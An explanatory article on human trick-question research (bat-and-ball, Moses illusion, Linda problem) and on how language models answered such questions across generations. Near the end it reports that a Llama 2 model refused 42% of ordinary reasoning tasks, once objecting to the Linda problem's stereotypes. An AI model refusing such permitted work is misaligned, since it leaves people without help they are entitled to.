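# How far human trick-question experiments can guide conclusions about AI reasoning

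## What a trick question is, and how people and language models answer one

A trick question is built so that a quick or habitual reading yields a particular wrong answer, called the lure, even though the person answering knows enough to get it right. Psychologists have used such questions to study human reasoning since at least the 1970s, because most people who get one wrong make the same mistake. More recently, researchers have put the same questions to language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text and then trained further to answer users. People who argue about whether these models reason cite the results, often alongside human failures on the same questions.

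The definition leaves out questions that are merely hard. Few people can find the square root of 19,163 in their heads, but no wrong number comes to mind, so there is no lure. The definition also leaves out questions the person could not have answered anyway, such as a question about Noah for someone who has never heard of him.

### Four trick questions

The best-known example concerns a bat and a ball that together cost $1.10. The bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. If the ball costs b dollars, the bat costs b + 1.00, so:

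b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10
2b = 0.10
b = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. The lure is 10 cents, the result of subtracting $1.00 from $1.10. A quick check shows that this is wrong, because a 10-cent ball and a bat costing a dollar more would come to $1.20. For a total T and a difference D, the correct answer is (T − D)/2 and the lure is T − D, which is twice the correct answer.

Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, combined this problem with two others to make the cognitive reflection test (CRT). All three are arithmetic trick questions with one strong lure each. In one of the others, lily pads double in area every day and cover a lake in 48 days, and the question is when they cover half of it. The answer is day 47, but the lure is 24. Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, most of them American undergraduates. On average they solved 1.24 of the three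 problems, with 33% solving none and 17% solving all three. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the best-scoring of the eleven groups, only 48% solved all three.

Low scores alone would not show that a lure was at work, but Frederick had other evidence. The lures dominated the wrong answers. People who got the bat-and-ball problem right had sometimes written 10 cents in the margin and crossed it out, never the reverse. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of other people would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62%, so the people who missed it thought it was easier. Respondents also did much better when a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana cost 13 cents more than the bagel. The algebra is identical (the bagel costs 12 cents), but 37 minus 13 takes a moment to work out, and by then a person is already calculating. Meyer and Frederick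 returned to the bat and ball in 2023 with 59 studies and more than 73,000 participants. *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, a researcher's summary of that work, lists the strength of the lure first among the findings.

A semantic illusion is a question with a false detail that readers tend to miss. The standard example is "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" The usual reply (the lure) is two, although the ark was Noah's. In the original 1981 study, Erickson and Mattson warned participants that some questions might be distorted and checked that they knew the relevant facts. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that participants still gave the lure 52.3% of the time. That figure rests on only four questions, so it is less precise than its decimal place suggests, but the effect has replicated well. In the 2020 paper's first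 experiment, 98 students had "can't say" as an option on every question and still chose the lure on 49% of the distorted ones. In later experiments, Speckmann and Unkelbach paid for correct answers, and the illusion shrank only slightly.

The Linda problem tests a rule of probability. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda as a single, outspoken and very bright woman of 31 who had studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and taken part in anti-nuclear protests. They then asked whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second statement cannot be more probable, even though it sounds more like her because the description fits a feminist. If five of every hundred women who fit the description are bank tellers, at most five can be feminist bank tellers. Tversky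 and Kahneman call this the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Of 142 undergraduates who chose between the two statements, 85% picked the longer one. In a version where people ranked eight statements about Linda, 89% of 88 undergraduates put the conjunction above "bank teller" alone, as did 85% of 32 doctoral students in decision science who had taken advanced courses in probability. The rate varied with the format. When 60 students chose which statement to bet on to win $10, 56% chose the longer one. When 64 social science graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated each statement on a scale, 36% rated the longer one higher. Researchers have long disputed whether such answers reflect errors of reasoning or sensible readings of an odd question, but the rule itself is not in doubt.

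Finally, some riddles rest on an unstated assumption. In one, a father and son are in a car crash and the father dies. The surgeon due to treat the boy refuses because the boy is the surgeon's son. The most likely explanation is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. The riddle reached a wide American audience in a 1972 episode of the comedy *All in the Family*. *When a stereotype dumbfounds* (Morehouse, Kurdi and colleagues, 2022) found that 82% of a nationally representative American sample failed to give that answer. Boston University's *BU research riddle reveals the depth of gender bias* describes earlier work in which only 14% of 197 students and 15% of 103 children gave it.

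Unlike the other three examples, this riddle has no single right answer and no single lure, which matters for scoring. The surgeon could be the boy's mother, but also a stepfather or the dead man's husband. People share the assumption that the surgeon is a man, but they explain the story in different ways. Some told Morehouse and colleagues that the dead father was a priest, or that the boy had been kidnapped as a baby. A researcher who counts every answer except "mother" as a failure is therefore measuring a stereotype, and only loosely measuring logic.

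### A trick depends on the habits of whoever answers

Whether a question tricks someone depends on both its wording and the reader's habits, and a small change to either can remove the trick. When Erickson and Mattson replaced Moses with Nixon, the illusion disappeared. Moses works because he resembles Noah. Both are old, male, biblical leaders, so readers who check only roughly whether a sentence fits what they remember will miss the error. The name's position in the sentence also matters. Büttner's doctoral thesis *Moses and the Ark* (2002), which tabulates two decades of such studies, lists a French experiment by Brédart and Modolo in which people missed the false detail 34.1% of the time in ordinary positions but only 9.2% of the time when the sentence opened by stressing it, as in "It was Moses who...".

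People's answers to a trick question can change even when its wording doesn't. Song and Schwarz, in *Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*, printed the Moses question in a hard-to-read font, and more people noticed the problem. The same font made people less accurate on ordinary questions, so it did not simply make them better readers. Knowledge also helps, though less than one might expect. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, point out that readers often miss the error when the Atlantic is called the largest ocean, yet later show that they know it is the Pacific. Morehouse and colleagues more than doubled the share of "mother" answers to the surgeon riddle by changing "son" to "child".

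The habits behind these errors are mostly good ones. About 80% of surgeons in the United States are men, people who ask about the ark usually get the name right, and a reader who stopped to verify every noun would read very slowly. Experimenters choose trick questions from the rare cases where these habits fail. So a question that tricks most people won't necessarily trick a responder with different habits, and that responder may get questions wrong that people find trivial.

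### Fast and slow thinking

The usual explanation of these errors divides thinking into two kinds. Fast thinking, which psychologists often call System 1, is automatic and takes little effort; Frederick's example is recognising one's mathematics teacher at the classroom door. Slow thinking, or System 2, takes attention and the deliberate use of rules, as in working out a square root. On this account, System 1 produces the lure immediately, and many people never use System 2 to check it because they tend to avoid effort. Those who answer correctly notice the lure, resist it and work through the problem. The CRT takes its name from this idea, because Frederick meant it to measure the ability or disposition to resist the first answer that comes to mind.

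That story is probably too simple. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, asked 100 people to answer each of 20 trivia questions twice. Half of the questions were distorted. People had to give their first answer within five seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses, which left little room to deliberate. They could take as long as they liked over the second. Accuracy on the distorted questions rose from 20.4% to 35.9%, so time did help. Final accuracy on the undistorted questions was 92%, which suggests that people knew the facts. But people were right both times on 19.2% of the distorted questions and moved from wrong to right on only 16.7%, so more than half of the correct final answers had been correct from the start. Even for people, then, a right answer to a trick question is not good evidence that slow thinking produced it.

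### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Developers first train the model to make these predictions on an enormous body of writing, then turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) explain in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that post-training for models meant to reason typically includes worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, and a phase in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

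A model that answers the bat-and-ball problem at once must work out the price using only the computation that goes into its next few tokens. In thinking mode, a setting in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, it can write the equation, simplify it, and then give the price. Each written step becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, compare this to a person working on a notepad. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that a model of the standard design cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass, and experiments in which the same model did better on hard mathematics when researchers let it write more before answering. A report that a model failed a trick question is therefore incomplete without the setting used.

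The two ways models answer resemble fast and slow thinking in people, and Hagendorff and colleagues label them System 1 and System 2. They say they use the labels for brevity and do not equate the processes in models with those in people. That caution seems right, because the labels describe whether a model answered at once or after written steps, not what happened inside it.

The training data of a model trained on a large share of the public web very likely contains many copies of the bat-and-ball problem and its answer. Frederick's paper alone has more than 5,000 citations, and the problem appears, usually with the solution, in textbooks, blogs and newspaper columns. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of a test question or its answer in a model's training data. The bat-and-ball problem may not be a trick question for such a model, because the habitual continuation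 is now "5 cents". The same familiarity can cause errors when someone alters a famous riddle so that the old answer no longer fits.

People also remember riddles, but psychologists can exclude those who already know the one being tested. Morehouse and colleagues asked participants whether they already knew the surgeon riddle, and in their first study kept only the 380 of 606 who did not. Nobody can screen a language model this way with much confidence, but researchers can write new questions. Hagendorff and colleagues prepared 200, including one in which a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together and the potato costs a dollar more than the camera (the camera costs 20 cents, and the lure is 40). A new question rules out recall of that particular answer but not the use of a learned pattern, since "subtract, then halve" solves every question of this type. A person who had seen enough of them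 would use the same shortcut.

### Competence and performance

Psychologists and linguists have long distinguished competence, which is what a system can do under good conditions, from performance, which is how well it does on a given occasion. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate the difference with one student who passes a test by cheating, without knowing the material, and another who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. They also describe an experimental language model that had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and then needed larger jars because the ____ "were too big". After a few internal steps of computation, the model favoured the wrong answer, "jars". With more steps and no retraining, it came to favour the correct one, "glow sticks".

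Calling something a trick question presupposes this distinction, because it assumes that the responder could have answered correctly. That assumption needs to be checked, and it may not hold for all people. Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) reports that Meyer and Frederick gave people a version of the bat-and-ball problem with the prices multiplied by a hundred and told them to consider whether the answer could be $5, which it was. Most still answered $10. Some of them may have been careless, but it is hard to believe that all of them could have solved the problem. For those who could not, it was a hard problem with an attractive wrong answer rather than a trick question.

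People draw three different kinds of inference about AI from trick questions, often without separating them. One is that a wrong answer shows a missing ability, for example that a model cannot do the algebra because it answered "10 cents". This inference can fail, as the anxious student shows, and as do people who know that Noah, not Moses, took the animals onto the ark but still answer "two".

It is also a mistake to conclude that people and a model think alike because both answer 10 cents. Two pupils can hand in the same wrong answer because one miscalculated and the other copied. To tell which pupil copied, a teacher has to look at their working or set a new problem on which miscalculating and copying would give different results.

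The last inference is that a model must have reasoned because it answered correctly. A model that says 5 cents may have worked the problem out, but it may also have seen the answer in training. Similarly, a person who gets the ball's price right may only be remembering it from a psychology lecture.

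## The argument that people fail trick questions too

Critics often treat a language model's wrong answer to a trick question as proof that it cannot reason. Defenders reply that most people get the same kind of question wrong, and nobody concludes that people cannot reason. The reply is reasonable, but it supports a narrower conclusion than many defenders suppose.

### A satire with the roles reversed

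In 2025, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander turned this argument into a comedy, *What Is Man, That Thou Art Mindful Of Him?*, published on Astral Codex Ten. In this mock podcast, God defends human beings against Iblis, the devil of Islamic tradition, who talks about humans the way critics talk about language models. Iblis grants that humans sometimes answer mathematics problems correctly but denies that they "truly understand math". He presents chat logs as evidence, including one of a man who can solve a kind of problem he met at school but can't do the same mathematics in an unfamiliar form. The other exhibits include the Linda problem, a comparison of two things that each weigh a pound, and a story about a surgeon.

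God answers most of these examples. He says the man with the mathematics problem had no scratchpad and would have done better in "Thinking Mode". The person who missed the Linda problem may have misread it, because the wording suggests that the first option means a bank teller who isn't a feminist. God adds that he never said humans were perfect. Iblis replies that anyone can excuse each failure separately, but that the only plausible explanation for the whole collection is that "humans are obligate bullshitters". He says they are used to surgeon stories that end with a man, so their thoughts go that way every time.

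The comedy works as a *reductio ad absurdum*. If Iblis's standard of proof were sound, it would follow that humans do not think. Readers are sure that humans do think, so they have to reject the standard, including when critics apply it to machines. Psychologists and philosophers have also seriously offered nearly all of God's excuses on behalf of people.

Without the jokes, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

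1. People fail trick questions.
2. People can reason.
3. So failing trick questions does not show that a system cannot reason.

The argument works by counterexample. A critic who concludes that a model cannot reason because it answered "10 cents" assumes that nothing able to reason would give such an answer. One person who can reason and gives that answer is enough to refute the assumption, so it doesn't matter how many people fail or whether they resemble a language model in any other way.

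The two premises are in tension, though. The first holds only if the human answers are real errors. If the people who thought Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller had read the question sensibly and answered it well, they are not a counterexample. The second premise has to cover the specific ability that the question tests, not just some ability to reason. If those who miss the Linda problem cannot apply the conjunction rule at all, their errors are signs of a missing ability, as the critic takes errors to be. So the argument needs at least some people who had the ability and still got the question wrong. Psychologists and philosophers debated a similar question in the dispute named in the title of Samuels, Stich and Bishop's *Ending the Rationality Wars*.

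### Whether people who fail have the ability

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people answer the Linda problem by resemblance, judging how probable it is that Linda is a bank teller by how well she fits their picture of one. To test this, they had one group of students rank the eight statements about Linda by probability and another group rank them by how closely she resembled the typical member of the class each statement described. The average ranks correlated at 0.98, so the two groups put the statements in almost the same order.

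Tversky and Kahneman also tested the excuse that Alexander later gave to God, that people take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist". On that reading, the usual answer breaks no rule of probability. They had 119 students rate the probability of each statement on a nine-point scale, which gave the students less reason to treat the two statements as alternatives. Even so, 82% rated the longer statement higher. For 75 other students, they added the words "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to the shorter statement, and 57% still rated the longer one higher. The misreading may explain some of the errors, but probably not most of them.

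Doctors made the same error about patients. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 internists problems such as one about a woman with blood clots in her lung after gallbladder surgery. Shortness of breath is typical of that condition, and partial paralysis is very unusual. The doctors tended to rank the two symptoms together as more probable than the paralysis alone. Across five such problems, an average of 91% of the direct comparisons broke the conjunction rule. Of 62 doctors who answered a follow-up question, 60 said they had understood that the patient might have other symptoms. In a separate group discussion, Tversky and Kahneman showed 24 doctors their errors on the same questionnaire. None defended their answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed.

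Those 24 physicians are about as strong a case as there could be for the shared-failure argument. Once somebody pointed out their mistake, they saw it and accepted that it was elementary. Undergraduates are weaker support. Tversky and Kahneman showed 58 of them an argument for each answer to the Linda problem. The valid argument was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 65% were more convinced by the invalid one, that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. In interviews, students generally accepted the conjunction rule in the abstract but did not see that it determined the answer. It is not obvious whether someone in that position has the relevant ability.

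*Reason and Rationality* describes the pessimistic reading of such results, that ordinary people lack the underlying competence for many reasoning tasks and rely on simple rules of thumb. The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen had argued in 1981, two years before the Linda paper, that no experiment could establish this. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed his paper with more than two dozen commentaries, including one by Kahneman and one by Tversky.

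In the reconstruction given by Stich (1985) in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, Cohen argued that standards of good reasoning come from people's intuitions about particular inferences, which logicians tidy into the simplest system that captures most of them. A psychologist describing people's competence at reasoning would start from the same intuitions and tidy them in the same way. The psychologist would therefore arrive at the same system as the logicians, and human competence could never fall short of the standard. People would still make mistakes, much as fluent speakers garble sentences when tired or distracted, but a garbled sentence doesn't show that the speaker has the wrong grammar. Cohen attributed other apparent errors to a lack of mathematical education, or to experimenters who had applied the wrong standard.

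Stich, also a philosopher, replied that grammar differs from one speaker to another, and asked why competence at reasoning should not differ too. If it does, Cohen has to say whose competence sets the standard. If each person's own does, any blunder is correct for someone whose own rules of reasoning produce it, and if the majority's does, any sufficiently common blunder is correct. Stich thinks that people defer to experts, and that experiments are needed to find out how closely ordinary competence matches the experts'. That seems right. Cohen had made it true by definition that people are rational, which is a poor way to settle a question about what they can do.

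Cohen's argument would not help a defender of language models even if it succeeded. It guarantees human competence because it takes the standards of logic from human intuitions, and nobody takes those standards from a machine's intuitions. Cohen (2008), in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, a reprint of the 1981 paper, also makes the plainer and more useful point that societies later recruit the students who do badly in these experiments to run their most sophisticated institutions. This supports the second premise with evidence from outside the experiments. What people do the rest of the time shows that they can reason. The equivalent evidence for a language model would be its record on other work.

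### Whether the errors are errors

Cohen's defence of human reasoning was largely philosophical, but Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer, psychologists at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, ran experiments. In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (1999), they argued that people who get the Linda problem wrong are often answering a different question. In ordinary language, "probable" can mean plausible, credible or supported by the evidence. People also expect a speaker to tell them things for a reason. Linda's description is irrelevant to a question about the mathematics of sets, so a cooperative listener looks for a meaning of "probable" that makes the description relevant. If the question is which statement makes the more plausible story, "feminist bank teller" is a reasonable answer.

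In their first study, 18 students in Munich ranked the statements about Linda, and 15 broke the conjunction rule. The students then explained what "probability" meant in the problem to an imaginary person with limited German. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who had broken the rule gave no mathematical paraphrase.

In the next study, students first used the description to rate how good an example Linda was of a bank teller, a feminist and a feminist bank teller. They then had less reason to think that the question about probability was also about resemblance. Of these students, 59% broke the rule, compared with 88% of those who went straight to the probability question. Among students who thought aloud as they worked, the figures were 27% and 82%. Hertwig and Gigerenzer could not explain why thinking aloud made the difference larger.

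Replacing the word "probability" had the largest effect. When students read about 200 women who fitted Linda's description and estimated how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, none of 20 broke the rule in one study and 3 of 23 did in another. Tversky and Kahneman had seen a similar effect and thought that a definite number of people helped respondents to picture one group inside another. Hertwig and Gigerenzer tested whether the number or the wording made the difference. When they kept "how many" but removed the number 200, 4 of 25 students broke the rule. When they kept the 200 women but asked for the probability that one of them, picked at random, was a bank teller and the probability that she was a feminist bank teller, 16 of 24 did. The wording seems to have mattered much more than having a definite number of people to picture.

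These studies used small groups of students, and the effect of asking for frequencies varies. Hertwig and Gigerenzer cite an experiment by other researchers in which it was only four percentage points. They also attribute nearly half of the usual difference to the form of the answer, because people break the rule less often when they estimate a number than when they rank statements. Still, a good part of the most famous result in the field probably comes from how people understand the word "probability". Tversky and Kahneman's checks do not rule this out. The doctors confirmed that a patient with one symptom could have others, but nobody asked them what they took "probability" to mean.

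The explanation has more trouble with problems that leave the word out. In one, Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones. Someone would roll it 20 times, and students could win $25 if the sequence they had picked turned up. Two of the options were RGRRR and GRGRRR. The longer sequence is the shorter one with an extra G in front, so it cannot turn up unless the shorter one does. Starting from any given roll, it is only two-thirds as likely:

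P(GRGRRR) = 2/3 × P(RGRRR)

Yet 65% of the students who played for real money chose the longer sequence, which has a larger share of green and so looks more like the die. Hertwig and Gigerenzer repeat a suggestion that students may have thought they were betting on the number of reds and greens in any order. On that reading, the longer option is better, with a probability of 8.2% against 4.1%. Some students may have thought so, but this explanation needs a new misreading for a new problem, which lends some support to Iblis's complaint about excuses.

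The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West studied who gets these problems right. In *Individual Differences in Reasoning* (2000) they reported that students with higher scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test, more often gave the textbook answer to many of the classic problems, including Linda. Students who did well on one problem also tended to do well on others. Passing lapses of attention, which Cohen's defence relies on, should occur more or less at random and would not produce this pattern. The pattern also counts against the idea that the usual answer to the Linda problem is the intelligent one, since the most able students should then prefer it. Hertwig and Gigerenzer could reply that students who do well on tests are good at guessing what the tester means. The correlations were also modest, and on a few problems they disappeared or reversed.

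The people who fail the Linda problem therefore probably include some who misread the question, some who could have applied the rule but didn't, and some who could not have applied it.

 

The shared-failure argument needs only the middle group, and another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments shows that it exists. They asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. The second figure cannot be larger than the first, but 65% of 147 students made it larger. When Tversky and Kahneman first asked for the percentage of men over 55, and left the other two questions as they were, the error rate fell to 31%. When they also replaced percentages with numbers out of 100 men, it fell to 11%. If the groups were alike, these figures set a minimum for the share of students who would fail the original version and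 pass the easiest one:

P(fail the original, pass the easiest) ≥ 0.65 − 0.11 = 0.54

So at least half of these students could follow the rule but would have broken it with the original wording. The extra question helps them somewhat by prompting them to think of the older men as a group, but they still have to see that the older men with heart attacks are only some of the men with heart attacks. Both premises hold for these students, although one such student would have been enough.

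### Judging machines against an idealised human

Some people expect a reasoning system never to fall for a trick question, even though humans have a mixed record themselves. The philosopher Cameron Buckner attributes this expectation to a bias that he calls "anthropofabulation" in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021). It combines the assumption that only the human way of doing something counts as doing it with an exaggerated idea of how well humans do it. People get this exaggerated idea from introspection and from their culture. They think they weigh the facts calmly and know their own motives, but a large body of psychology suggests that they often do neither.

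Buckner takes the diagnosis from research on animals. Experimenters have compared children sitting on a familiar caregiver's lap with chimpanzees facing strangers from behind Plexiglas, and attributed the difference in scores to species. They overlooked the lap because they assumed that human performance did not depend on such support. Buckner also distrusts words such as "real" and "genuine" in front of "learning" or "intelligence", because a critic can tighten their meaning whenever a machine passes the previous test, and a critic could do the same with Iblis's "truly".

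Human experiments with trick questions are a good remedy for the second part of the bias. A critic who wants to claim that no reasoning being would miss a certain question can look up how many people miss it. Buckner's own examples, however, are systems that classify images and play games. He leaves language out because he thinks it needs separate treatment, although he expects the same biases there. He also says that rebutting bad criticisms does not show that the machines think as people do.

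In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the Johns Hopkins psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that researchers should separate competence from performance in machines as routinely as psychologists do in people. An experiment he ran with Zhenglong Zhou shows why. Image-recognition systems confidently label patterns that look meaningless to people as objects, and critics had taken this as a sign that the systems don't see as humans do. But the systems had to choose from a fixed list of names and could not answer that the picture showed nothing. When Zhou and Firestone gave people a list too and asked them to guess the machine's choice, the people guessed well. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, an earlier draft of his paper, adds that such comparisons often set a machine's snap judgement against a person's considered one. A critic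 does the same when comparing a model's immediate answer to the bat-and-ball problem with the answer of someone who has checked the sum.

Critics have also used the distinction between competence and performance against language models. Millière (2024) notes in *Language Models as Models of Language* that people have dismissed the models as irrelevant to linguistic theory on the ground that they capture how people use language and not the knowledge underneath. It is unfair to excuse human errors as mere performance while also dismissing machine successes as mere performance. An even-handed critic would allow that a model's right and wrong answers can both mislead.

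Defending models this way has a danger too, because anyone can relabel any failure as "performance". Buckner himself warns that people define competences differently, so a disagreement about values can look like one about facts. This worry doesn't apply to the health-survey students, because Tversky and Kahneman found conditions under which most of them succeeded. Anyone who credits a model with a hidden ability should be able to name such conditions too.

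### How far the counterexample reaches

A one-line program that subtracts the second number in a problem from the first will answer 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem, as most people do, but it does not reason. A system can therefore make a human error without reasoning, so the argument gives no positive evidence that a language model reasons. Alexander's comedy makes this easy to miss. Readers already know that humans think, so they agree when God says that humans are "obviously thinking about it" even if they can't get the answer at once, but whether language models think is the point in dispute.

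The counterexample also covers only the questions that people miss, and Iblis chose his examples from those. If a model fails a question that almost everyone gets right, the first premise is false for that question, and human errors can't be used to defend the model. A defender can still argue, with Firestone, that limitations specific to machines hide what they can do. That may be true, but showing it requires evidence about the machine.

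Even on questions that people do miss, the failure rate often drops when the wording or content changes. One example is the selection task, a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. People see four cards and a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other", and have to say which cards they must turn over to check it. The answer is the vowel and the odd number, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose the vowel alone, or the vowel and the even number. Stich reports that only five of 128 university students were right when given a version with circles instead of letters and numbers. But when the task used envelopes instead of cards, and the rule was that a sealed envelope must carry a fivepenny stamp, 22 of 24 people in one experiment got it right.

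A critic can use this to improve the rule that the counterexample refuted. The revised rule would say that a system lacks an ability if it keeps failing even with a warning, familiar wording and time to think. "People fail too" answers this rule only if people who have the ability also fail under those conditions, and some may. People miss the Moses question even after a warning, and some of Wason's participants saw a card that broke the rule they were testing and still insisted that they had not needed to look at it. But failures are rarer with this much help, and those that remain are better evidence of a missing ability, in people as well as machines.

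A model may give the same answer as people for reasons unrelated to theirs. The argument that people fail trick questions too doesn't depend on a shared cause, but this possibility weakens a common extension of it, that a model's mistakes are human mistakes and deserve the same excuse. Stich offers a reason why the extension is so appealing. He suggests that people describe others as having beliefs when they take them to be relevantly like themselves, and that only an error they cannot imagine making undermines this description. If he is right, a model that answers "10 cents" will seem more like a thinker than one that answers "a purple cent", however each produced its answer. That impression would come from how people judge others, so it would be weak evidence about the model itself.

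At one point in the satire, Iblis stops arguing about single failures and points to all of them together. A large and varied collection of errors can be better evidence than any one of them, but only if the collector did not go looking for errors. Tversky and Kahneman say they designed their problems to produce conjunction errors, and that their results are not an unbiased estimate of how common such errors are. A list of a model's most embarrassing answers is likewise not an unbiased estimate of how often the model makes errors.

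The argument shows only that a wrong answer to a trick question does not prove that the person or system that gave it cannot reason, or even that they lack the particular ability the question requires. The answer can still be evidence, and its strength depends on how often a system with the ability would give the same answer under the same conditions, compared with a system without it.

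## Human trick questions given to language models

Researchers have given human trick questions to language models released since 2018. The earliest models got the questions wrong without giving the lure. Later, larger models gave the lure more often than people do. Since ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, models have mostly answered correctly. Because the results differ between models, anyone who cites a result has to name the model.

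### How the lure appeared and disappeared

*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) is the fullest record of the early years. It is the published version of the study with the potato and the camera. Of its 200 new questions, 150 imitated the CRT, with 50 modeled on each of three problems. The first was the bat-and-ball problem. In the second, 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and the task is to say how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets (the answer is 5 minutes, and the lure is 100). The third was the lily pad problem. In one variant, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the task is to say when the cave is half full (the answer is day 59, and the lure is 30). The other 50 questions were semantic illusions, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills.

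Ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, answered every question once. The researchers recruited 500 people online, gave each of them four questions, and dropped the 45 who admitted to using a language model or other outside help. They classified each answer as correct, a lure or another error. Babbage, curie and davinci are versions of GPT-3, in increasing order of size. The results on the CRT questions for the human group and five of the models were as follows, in percent.

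| | Correct | Lure | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-babbage | 15 | under 5 | over 80 |
| GPT-3-curie | 15 | 21 | 64 |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5 | 80 | 15 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59 | 15 | 26 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96 | 0 | 4 |
| People | 38 | 55 | 7 |

The small models failed because they could not follow the question. GPT-1 replied "a lot" when asked about the bats. To give the lure, a model has to recognize that the question asks for a number of days, find the 60 and halve it, which GPT-1 could not do. Progress in following questions is not visible from the scores alone, since babbage got three times as many questions right as davinci-003. Nearly all of babbage's correct answers were to widget-type questions, where the right answer is the number that appears most often, and babbage tended to repeat the most frequent number whatever the question.

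The semantic illusions produced a similar pattern. Davinci-003 gave the lure on 72% of them and was correct on 18%, while ChatGPT-3.5 was correct on 74% and ChatGPT-4 on 88%. People gave the lure 64% of the time. Hagendorff and colleagues checked that a model knew the relevant fact before they counted its answer as a lure. If a model named Gaudí as the architect of the Sagrada Família "in Madrid", they started a new conversation and asked where the church was. If the model did not know, they counted its answer as another kind of error. They did not run this check on people, so the 64% probably includes some answers from people who did not know the fact.

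Nicolas Yax and colleagues found much the same sequence with their own new versions of the CRT and the Linda problem. In *Do Large Language Models reason like us?*, their summary of the study, they report that the oldest models produced no sensible answers, a middle generation favoured the lure, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 did better than people. Because two teams found this pattern with different questions, it is unlikely to have come from the wording of one set. But both teams worked mainly with OpenAI's models, and the models in each study differed in more than size.

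### Answers without written reasoning

ChatGPT may have succeeded because it wrote out its working. ChatGPT-3.5 did so in 97% of its CRT answers and ChatGPT-4 in 85%, whereas davinci-003 gave only the answer. Hagendorff and colleagues tested this explanation by telling ChatGPT to answer without working and by prompting davinci-003 to write its working out.

First they added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to each question for davinci-003. The model then wrote out its reasoning every time, and lured answers fell from 80% to 29%. Correct answers rose only from 5% to 28%, while other errors rose from 15% to 43%, so other mistakes replaced more than half of the lured answers that disappeared.

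The researchers then told the ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer without explaining it, which stopped all written reasoning. ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before. ChatGPT-4's correct answers fell from 95% to 88%, and the lure answers it gave rose from none to 10%. If written reasoning had been the main reason for ChatGPT-4's success, its answers should have become roughly similar to davinci-003's, but they remained very different.

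Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that the ChatGPT models had acquired good intuitions, as a person might after meeting many such problems. They also showed how quickly a model can acquire them by returning to davinci-003 and putting solved examples of the same type before each question. Accuracy rose from 2% to 92% on the widget type after two examples, from 12% to 92% on the doubling type after seven, and from 0% to 78% on the bat-and-ball type after 30. The types with harder shortcuts needed more examples. The shortcut is to repeat the time given for the widget type, to subtract one day for the doubling type, and to subtract one price from the other and halve the result for the bat-and-ball type.

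None of this explains what OpenAI changed. The difference probably isn't due to size, because the company says it made ChatGPT-3.5 by training davinci-003 further for conversation. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that more training on human ratings of answers may have helped, or that the new training data contained enough CRT-like questions. OpenAI published too little for them to tell which. Training on human ratings can't be enough by itself, since davinci-003 had already received some and still gave the lure four times out of five.

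### Errors that people rarely make

Davinci-003's wrong answers on the CRT were mostly the ones people typically give, but *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) found that most wrong answers in a broader test differed from the usual human errors. Seven models were each given twelve tasks from the psychology of reasoning, including the Linda problem and Wason's selection task, ten times per task. GPT-4 did best, with a correct answer and sound reasoning 69% of the time. The usual human error made up 37% of Claude 2's wrong answers and a smaller share of every other model's. The rest were mostly faulty logic, bad arithmetic or false statements, and sometimes a model reasoned correctly and then gave a different answer. The largest Llama 2 model declined to answer 42% of the time, and one of its responses criticized the Linda problem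 for containing harmful gender stereotypes.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Several of the twelve tasks require calculating with probabilities, which can go wrong in many ways, and the models usually gave long explanations. Davinci-003 also made more miscellaneous errors once it started writing out algebra. On the Linda problem, which needs no calculation, the errors were quite similar to people's. Claude 2 gave the usual human answer in at least seven of ten runs and GPT-3.5 in at least six.

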